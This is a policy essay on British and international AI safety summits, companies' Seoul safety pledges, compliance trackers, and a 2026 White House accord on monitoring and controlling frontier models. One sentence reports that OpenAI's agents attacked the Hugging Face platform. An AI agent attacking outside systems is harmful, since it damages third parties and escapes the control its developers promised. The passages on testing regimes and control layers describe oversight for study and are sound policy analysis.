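On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and voluntary safety measures the companies might take.

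The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but included no policy request. That omission probably helped the Center collect signatures, since people who disagreed about remedies could all sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, although none had signed the pause letter. Sunak told broadcasters the same day that the government was "looking very carefully at this" and mentioned his meeting with the company heads the week before, as reported in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

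On 5 June Matt Clifford, a technology investor and government adviser, warned that within two years AI could help produce weapons that "kill many humans". He called for global regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Two days later Sunak announced the summit.

### What caused the summit?

The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is the best single document on this point. Near the top, it notes that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the previous week of dangers comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This plainly refers to the extinction statement, though the announcement does not name the Center for AI Safety. It also lists Sunak's conversations on the subject with G7 leaders at Hiroshima in May and with the three company heads. The technology secretary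 had also held a round table with senior AI figures. The announcement lists no meetings with advocacy groups, and none between Sunak and independent researchers. All the outside endorsements come from company executives.

The fullest account of the May meeting appeared in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center did not publish the statement until six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or the sources may have mixed up two conversations.

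The date matters because, in the same account, Sunak invited the executives to a summit that Britain was already planning. If that is right, the statement was published too late to cause the decision to hold a summit and could only have strengthened the existing plan. But if the conversation took place in June and the sources misdated it to May, the statement could have come before the decision.

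| Date in 2023 | Event | Evidence of a link to the summit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Pause letter | Timing only; it is absent from the announcement |
| 19–21 May | G7 meeting in Hiroshima | Cited in the announcement |
| 24 May | Sunak meets three company heads | Cited in the announcement; TIME's sources place an invitation to the summit here |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Cited in the announcement without its organiser's name |
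| 5 June | Clifford's warning | Timing only, though he later represented Sunak in preparing the summit |

Press accounts tended to fill these gaps by relying on the order of events. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), for example, presents the June announcement in the context of a "state of panic" among policymakers and the hundreds of signatures on the extinction statement. This is a reasonable reading of the mood, but it doesn't establish what Sunak would have done without the statement.

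Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. He hoped to persuade President Biden that Britain should lead on AI, with a global regulator based there and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). The announcement also presented Brexit as an advantage because Britain could now act faster. Given these ambitions, Sunak might have held an AI summit without any open letter.

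Prestige and investment explain less well why the summit was about safety, since a government seeking them could have held a meeting about growth or public services. Sunak gave part of the reason six days before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He read out the extinction statement in full. He called the risk uncertain and unlikely, but argued that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". By his own account, it mattered who had signed the statement. In June, when an interviewer asked whether he believed in existential risk, he had talked first about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

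The Center for AI Safety therefore has a fair claim to have shaped how the government described the problem, which would count as medium influence on the scale Rietig uses. But it can't claim all the credit, because the company heads had been in Downing Street before the statement came out. Hassabis was a signatory and a company head who also advised the government, so it is hard to say in which role he was speaking when he and Sunak discussed extinction.

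### Who was in the room

The British government drew up the guest list. In October, Clifford announced that only 100 people could come because the venue was small, Verdict reported. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 confirmed governments and organisations besides the host: 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 bodies under the heading "academia and civil society". Either the limit was not strict or some of them did not attend for the whole event.

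Half of the 40 industry bodies at the summit had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The industry list included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the defence contractors Palantir and Helsing. It also included Conjecture and Apollo Research, two small firms that work on AI safety.

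Most of the 46 members of the "Academia and civil society" group were universities, learned societies and general think tanks. On a rough sorting, seven were organisations most concerned with severe risk: the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety (the organisers of the two letters), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center, Concordia AI from Beijing and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Six were in the rights camp on the other side of the argument: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and REAL ML.

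So the list doesn't support the simplest version of the complaint, that the host invited only doomsayers. But it includes no trade unions, consumer associations or large human rights organisations such as Amnesty International. ControlAI and PauseAI weren't on it either. PauseAI's supporters stood at the gate with placards, asking for a halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Advocates who attended the summit also faced limits. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the main discussions took place behind closed doors. Vidushi Marda of REAL ML, who is based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society delegates came from Britain and the United States. She also told Perrigo that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture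 and one of the most vocal people warning of extinction from AI, was much happier with the summit. He thought Britain had done something phenomenal, though he added that the summit was for laying groundwork and that policy gets made elsewhere.

The second day was more selective, and its session on testing produced the summit's only deal with the companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the session's participants as leaders from ten countries and the European Union, and executives from ten AI companies. It does not list any advocacy groups or China, which had agreed to the Declaration the day before.

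### The letter from those left out

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Three British bodies coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn (2023) of Connected by Data set out the complaint in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included the American, European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, although both are on the government's list of attendees.

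The summit's critics objected that the people whom AI already affects had no proper part in the meeting, while the companies that build it were helping to shape the rules. They also objected that speculation about remote risks from frontier AI had pushed out discussion of harms that exist now. Their examples included an algorithm that fires someone, a lender that profiles applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited methods of predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed by a few large firms.

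The letter's signatories mainly demanded that communities exposed to harm and a wide range of experts have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in later work. In the passages that Cantwell-Corn quotes, they did not ask for a particular law or institution. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. The letter's three organisers were due to speak at an alternative event in London, the AI and Society Forum, the day before the summit.

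The government's defence included Clifford's point about the limited space at the venue. A minister also later told UK Parliament that officials had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" before the summit. A real conversation is also possible among 100 people but not at a conference of thousands, as the chaos at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit suggests.

Limited space is a weak justification for the guest list, though. The government chose the venue in August, partly for its wartime history, and the venue's size doesn't explain which guests were invited. The summit could have given one of the 40 industry places to the TUC, which represents 5.5 million workers through its member unions, with little loss. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, described the attendees from its sector as "a very few selected representatives".

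### What governments agreed to

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about three pages long. It opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to risks "in those domains of daily life", such as housing, employment, justice and health. The governments call fairness, accountability, bias and privacy critically important issues that need attention.

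The more novel part of the declaration concerns frontier AI. Signatories recognise two kinds of danger, deliberate misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They mention cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accept that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both signed. A year earlier, few diplomats would have expected the two governments to approve a text that mentioned the alignment problem.

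The commitments are worded much more softly. Governments "resolve" to do four things: work together on the broad range of AI risks, cooperate more on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research, and keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. On frontier risks, they promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They say that companies building powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about their plans. They also agree that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024.

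The Declaration is therefore a statement of concern. The table compares it and the summit's other results with the requests in the three letters.

| Request | Letter | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause in training the largest models | Future of Life Institute | None |
| New regulators, audits and liability | Future of Life Institute | No new regulator or liability; voluntary testing |
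| Public money for safety research | Future of Life Institute | Support for a research network; a British institute |
| Global priority for the risk of extinction | Center for AI Safety | Recognition of possible catastrophic harm; the word "extinction" does not appear |
| Action on present harms | Civil society groups | Recognition that they need attention; no specific measure |
| An equal seat for affected communities | Civil society groups | A promise to involve partners "as appropriate" |

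The Declaration's paragraph on everyday risks might be a small success for the critics. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo that early signs had pointed to a summit almost entirely about distant harms, and she welcomed what seemed to be a late change in its scope. Earlier criticism and the preferences of the invited countries are the likelier causes. The open letter of 30 October almost certainly came too late, because diplomats rarely reopen a text that 28 countries have to approve in two days. The government has not published successive drafts of the Declaration, so outsiders cannot tell when the paragraph was added.

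### The testing arrangement

Sunak's main announcement on the second day was that AI companies would let governments test new models before release. He had already got Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to agree to something similar at the May meeting, and on 12 June he had told a London technology conference that they would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the November arrangement differed. The obvious change was that it involved more companies and more governments.

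The June promise had settled little. TIME later reported that officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let testers examine it directly. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might ask for the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run most of their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that the request had been a mistake.

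A second disagreement was about secrecy. The tests would run on the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. For example, they would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

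This led to tests. By January 2025 British officials had examined 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But participation remained voluntary, with no penalty for withholding access. In April 2024 press reports said that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain access to the models they were about to release. The companies made wider promises at Seoul the following month.

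### The British institute

The AI Safety Institute was the summit's most solid result because it had money and staff. Sunak announced it in his October speech and said at the summit that the taskforce would become this new, permanent body, as Perrigo reported. It inherited the £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before then, only the companies could do this kind of testing, and they had a commercial interest in releasing their models whatever the tests found.

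The institute had no legal power to obtain a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. Britain also had limited jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. The institute often did not publish its results or say whether the companies had acted on them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks. He also said it was hard to avoid staying on good terms with the companies "if you're in a purely voluntary regime".

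Sunak intended it to work this way. In his speech he rejected a "rush to regulate" on principle and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. That is a reasonable argument for testing first, but a less convincing one against giving the testers a right to see the models, since that right would have helped the government understand them.

Advocates of caution seem to have had more effect on how the government spent the taskforce's £100 million than on how much it spent. The government committed the money in April, before the extinction statement and before it announced any summit, so the statement cannot explain the budget. The official account of the May meeting already described safety as part of the taskforce's work, and safety became the main emphasis after June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology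 investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times in April calling for a slower race towards what he called God-like AI.

During the summit, the American commerce secretary announced a separate US institute. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) took this as a sign that the United States would not give up leadership to Britain. Earlier that week, President Biden had signed an order requiring companies to tell the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models, which went further than anything agreed at Bletchley.

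### The origin of the International AI Safety Report

In the same October speech, Sunak proposed a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science of climate change for governments. At the summit he announced that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full report followed in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

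Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and he was already advising the British taskforce. His appointment gave a central job to a scientist who took the severe risks seriously, and this access lasted much longer than the two-day summit. But the idea of using the climate panel as a model came from several sources and cannot easily be credited to any one of them. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI along those lines in 2018. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

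The report is meant to give governments a common set of facts. It does not commit them to anything, so its influence depends on whether they use it in later decisions.

### Effective altruism and the British government

Much of the argument about Bletchley concerned effective altruism, a movement that developed partly in Oxford and whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and wealthy supporters paid for research and policy work on it. Press reports in September 2023 traced the movement's connections into the British government.

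Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce had just announced had received money from donors associated with the movement. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. There were also personal links. In June Clifford had encouraged an effective altruism conference in London to consider jobs or secondments in government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's advisers, and its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was arranging to work one day a week in the technology ministry before the summit.

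Whittlestone's secondment and the briefing for Sunak's advisers deserve the most weight, because they fit Rietig's finding about early advice and insiders. In August, when the secondment was under discussion, Sunak had already announced the summit but officials were still preparing its content. The paper's effect looks smaller on close inspection. It was co-written by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others, and came out in July, after the government had used the word "frontier" for AI systems in its 7 June announcement. The paper also discussed licences for developers of the most powerful models, but no licensing scheme came out of Bletchley.

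The government denied that the movement had shaped its policy and said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with effective altruism, said that groups like his had been petitioning ministers for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it. He thought circumstances had changed. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 supports his view, since it made ministers everywhere pay attention to AI within months, including those whom no effective altruist had briefed. But it doesn't explain why the British government concentrated on loss of control rather than jobs or copyright. The advisers and the two letters explain that choice better.

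### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Abby Burke of Open Rights Group argued that the focus on future, apocalyptic risks hid the fact that British public bodies were already using automated systems in ways that exposed people to error and bias. The programme partly supports her argument, since the testing arrangement, the institute's main work and Bengio's report all deal with the most advanced models. The signatories' complaints about hiring, lending and policing received one paragraph of recognition.

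It is harder to show that these issues would have done better if nobody had mentioned extinction. The government had decided to leave them to existing regulators in its March white paper, two months before the extinction statement. It gave existential risk very little weight at the time. Ministers disliked new AI laws in general and would probably have disliked one about algorithmic management with or without a summit. The severe-risk groups took mostly attention from the rights groups in 2023. That is a real loss for campaigners, who depend on it, but Bletchley did not displace any pending law.

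A related charge is that fear of future systems benefits AI companies. On this view, if the danger comes from models that only a few firms can build, governments rely on those firms for expertise and delay regulating products already for sale. Kak spoke of "complete industry capture". Some people who feared extinction agreed with at least part of this. Andrea Miotti, then at Conjecture and later the founder of ControlAI, said close ties to AI companies had made part of the effective altruism movement subservient to them. Open Philanthropy answered that people inspired by the movement had warned about AI before today's companies existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

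The results support the critics on this point. The companies could accept everything Britain got at the summit: voluntary tests, an institute without powers and a scientific report. The requests that would have constrained them most, a pause and mandatory rules, were not adopted. But Sunak's own dislike of regulation would also explain this outcome, so it does not show that the companies wrote the agenda. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a reception at Google DeepMind on the eve of the summit that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. A government with that outlook needed little lobbying to avoid regulating the companies. The results do suggest that the severe-risk groups had influence mainly where their requests were acceptable to both the government and the companies.

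Opinions of the summit were more mixed than the open letter suggests. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, credited Sunak beforehand with attempting global leadership, and afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, thought he could point to some successes. The dispute over effective altruism continued long after Sunak lost office in 2024. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European rights group AlgorithmWatch, is a fairly moderate version of the criticism. The group takes long-term risks seriously but complains that the movement receives "outsized resources" because its ideas suit Silicon Valley. By then the movement had also met the opposite criticism in the United States, where David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused its donors of paying for a "doomer" campaign against the industry. Roytburg (2025) reported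 that a defender, answering those who call the movement a cult, said one devoted to saving 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult".

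## The Seoul pledges of 2024 and what became of them

The companies promised little at Bletchley beyond letting governments test their models. They went further on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea opened a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish its own rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to build or release. The commitments were voluntary, but they were the closest AI companies had come, as a group, to the pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for a year earlier.

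### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the others as Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

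The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight duties. A company agrees to assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also agrees to explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft, and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing brings the risk down far enough.

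The remaining duties require companies to keep improving their methods, assign staff and money to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain what role outsiders play. The only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, which weakens the promise not to deploy. Suppose one company decides that a model is intolerable if it could help a novice make a known pathogen, and another draws the line at helping an expert make a new one. If a model could help only with the known pathogen, the first company could not deploy it, but the second could do so without breaking the promise. Under the text, thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has a right to reject them.

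The companies also agreed that their approaches to all eight duties "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. This is sensible in a young field, but it means that a company can withdraw a promise, explain why, and still comply with the text.

### What the governments signed

Governments made their own commitments at Seoul and did not sign the companies' pledges, though news reports sometimes confused the two. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI, according to the text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China was not among them. The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to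 help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard for judging the companies' thresholds, but governments had not produced one by the Paris summit, and the companies went on setting their own.

The plan with the most practical effect was to form a network of AI safety institutes. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists it among the results agreed by the ten countries and the EU. Britain had founded its institute after Bletchley, and several other governments were setting up their own. The network, which Kenya had also joined, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together to compare their methods. It has no authority over companies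 or its own members.

The network's emphasis has moved away from safety, at least in name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The joint work continued after a change of government in Washington that ended much else from 2023, possibly because measurement is less political than safety.

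### Where the idea of thresholds came from

Advocates and researchers can claim more credit for the Seoul pledges than for anything agreed at Bletchley. The idea came from ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which later became METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In September 2023 the team proposed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company would decide in advance which capabilities were too dangerous to handle with its existing safeguards, test for them, and stop if it found them. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, which is direct evidence of influence.

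The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit, it published a guide to safety practices that listed "responsible capability scaling" first, and asked leading companies to publish their own policies. The Seoul text kept the essential parts: thresholds, tests, safeguards and a promise to stop.

Three of the signatories had already done much of the work. Anthropic had its policy, OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework four days before the summit. OpenAI's Anna Makanju cited her company's framework when she endorsed the commitments. The requirement was new for the other 13 signatories. Seven of them later published frameworks, six in February 2025, around the deadline. The pledge very likely caused some of them to publish, because companies that were planning to do so anyway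 would probably have spread their documents over the year.

The UK government's announcement also carried praise from Beth Barnes of METR, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Yoshua Bengio. Their endorsements show that the government wanted their approval, but do not show that they helped to write the text. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, appeared as "Safety Advisor to xAI", one of the signatories, so it is difficult to separate the advocate from the company, as it was with Hassabis before Bletchley.

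Other advocates disliked the whole approach. ControlAI had campaigned against responsible scaling before Bletchley because it allowed companies to keep building more powerful models until their own tests showed that they should stop. Supporters thought a conditional pause was the most that companies would accept. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024, called the pledge nearly the best commitment possible. It also expressed concern that hardly anyone read such policies or checked whether companies followed them.

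### How well the companies complied

Neither host government appears to have published an assessment of compliance, so non-profits did the assessing. Even the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cited a civil society tracker when it described the pledges in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

That tracker came from The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog. It compared each company's published documents with the components of the Seoul text and announced its results nine days after the deadline. Ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague even at companies that had published on time, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

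METR counted documents without grading them, and its figures look more favourable. The early list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies, including a draft from xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. A journalist could therefore cite a respectable source for reporting either that ten companies had complied or that ten had fallen short. The dispute is over companies such as Meta and xAI, which published documents that The Midas Project judged incomplete. xAI took about six months to finish its draft, after saying it would do so within three.

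By late 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published policies from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Nvidia was the latest addition.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, examined what those 12 documents would commit a company to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries that manage dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how the company identifies risks, analyses them and treats them, and who inside the company is responsible. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be natural in a field with so little experience. They also found that vague wording made it difficult to predict what a company would do,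 or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. This second finding is more serious, because outsiders cannot enforce a promise if they cannot tell when a company has broken it.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that only five companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic again came first, with 2.66 points compared with 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The table lists these grades alongside the Seoul tracker's and the percentages SaferAI gave companies for risk management in July 2025.

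| Company | The Midas Project, February 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B-, the top grade | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- or lower | 33% | C |
| Google | B- or lower | 20% | C |
| Meta | Fell short of the pledge | 22% | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Fell short of the pledge | 18% | Fail |
| Mistral | Fell short of the pledge | Not rated | Fail |

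The assessors agree that Anthropic did best and that no company did well. They disagree about the middle of the rankings, where SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google and the Future of Life Institute put Meta behind Google, probably because they measured different things. A company can write a fairly thorough risk document and do little safety research, or the reverse.

All of these assessors worry about severe risks, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on them. Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because the businesses that use such models add their own controls. That complaint is fair for some of the 37 indicators, but it does not excuse Mistral's failure to publish the framework it had promised two governments.

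### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In early April a Google manager said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the product was ready, but by then Google had offered the model to all its users, including those who paid nothing. Google published a short report on 16 April and a fuller version, with the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, on 28 April. The fuller version mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

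PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. It then organised an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. TIME reported the letter on 29 August. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and of setting a dangerous precedent. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders that tested each model.

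Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. It also answered a question it had previously left open, saying that the institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google had given the institute access only after the public release.

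The parliamentarians had the facts right, but whether Google broke its pledge depends on how strictly one reads it. The companies promised public transparency without saying when, and they did not define "deploy". They also promised to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all", which Google had arguably not done until it named the testers. Late access for the British institute was probably not a breach, because the text refers to tests by a company's "home government", defined by the location of its headquarters, and Google's are in California. Google more clearly fell short of the spirit of the pledge, since a safety report helps the public decide whether to trust a release and is much less useful a month late.

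Google's conduct had changed by November 2025, when it launched Gemini 3 Pro and published a report under its safety framework at the same time. It also announced that the British institute had received early access and named the same three firms as outside assessors. This was close to what the letter's signatories had asked for, although Google did not adopt their definition of deployment.

The letter is not the only possible cause. Between the two releases, Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety report by the time a model reaches the market, and California passed a law with a similar requirement. Those duties would explain the timing of the report even if PauseAI had no influence. They explain less well why Google named its testers in August, in a direct reply to press questions about the letter. PauseAI can fairly claim credit for that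 disclosure, and perhaps some credit for what followed.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Advocates cared more about the promise to stop than about any other part of the framework idea. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. As TIME described the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Instead, the company promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

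Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that nobody would benefit if the company stopped while its competitors carried on. The argument has some force. If the most careful company stops, the others set the pace, and the careful one loses income for safety research and standing with governments. The new reports may also tell outsiders more than the old policy did.

But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its pledge as competition was increasing. The new condition also works badly if everyone adopts it. If three companies each promise to stop only when clearly ahead, none has to stop while they are level, however dangerous their models are. If one pulls clearly ahead, it alone must stop, and it can resume as soon as another catches up.

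OpenAI had loosened its policy before Anthropic did, reserving the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing competitors. The reviewers complained of moving goalposts. The institute's summary of the results, *AI Safety Index* (2026), adds that companies did this "despite calling publicly for a pause".

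These revisions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company could not keep below its thresholds. Yet Anthropic published the change and its reasons, as the clause on evolving approaches requires, so on a literal reading it followed the procedure for dropping that commitment.

Companies do sometimes hold back models. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* notes that OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. This is roughly what the companies promised at Seoul. But OpenAI made the decision after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, when it had commercial and legal reasons to be cautious even without a pledge.

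### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

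The signatories agreed on four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and prevents them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor checks it again. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the faults are fixed.

The pact's verbs are weaker than those used at Seoul. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, compared the text with the agreements his team used to negotiate. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. He wrote that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The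 word "will" appears once, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

He slightly understates the commitment in the text. Near the end, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to the long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a promise, though it has no date or definition of success.

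| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | Companies "will" carry out eight duties; "should" for many details | Companies "should" adopt four layers; "will" for meetings |
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| If a company cannot reduce a risk | It does not develop or deploy the model | It fixes the problems it finds |
| Outside checks | It explains what part outsiders play, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
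| Publication | A framework by February 2025 | None required in the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None |

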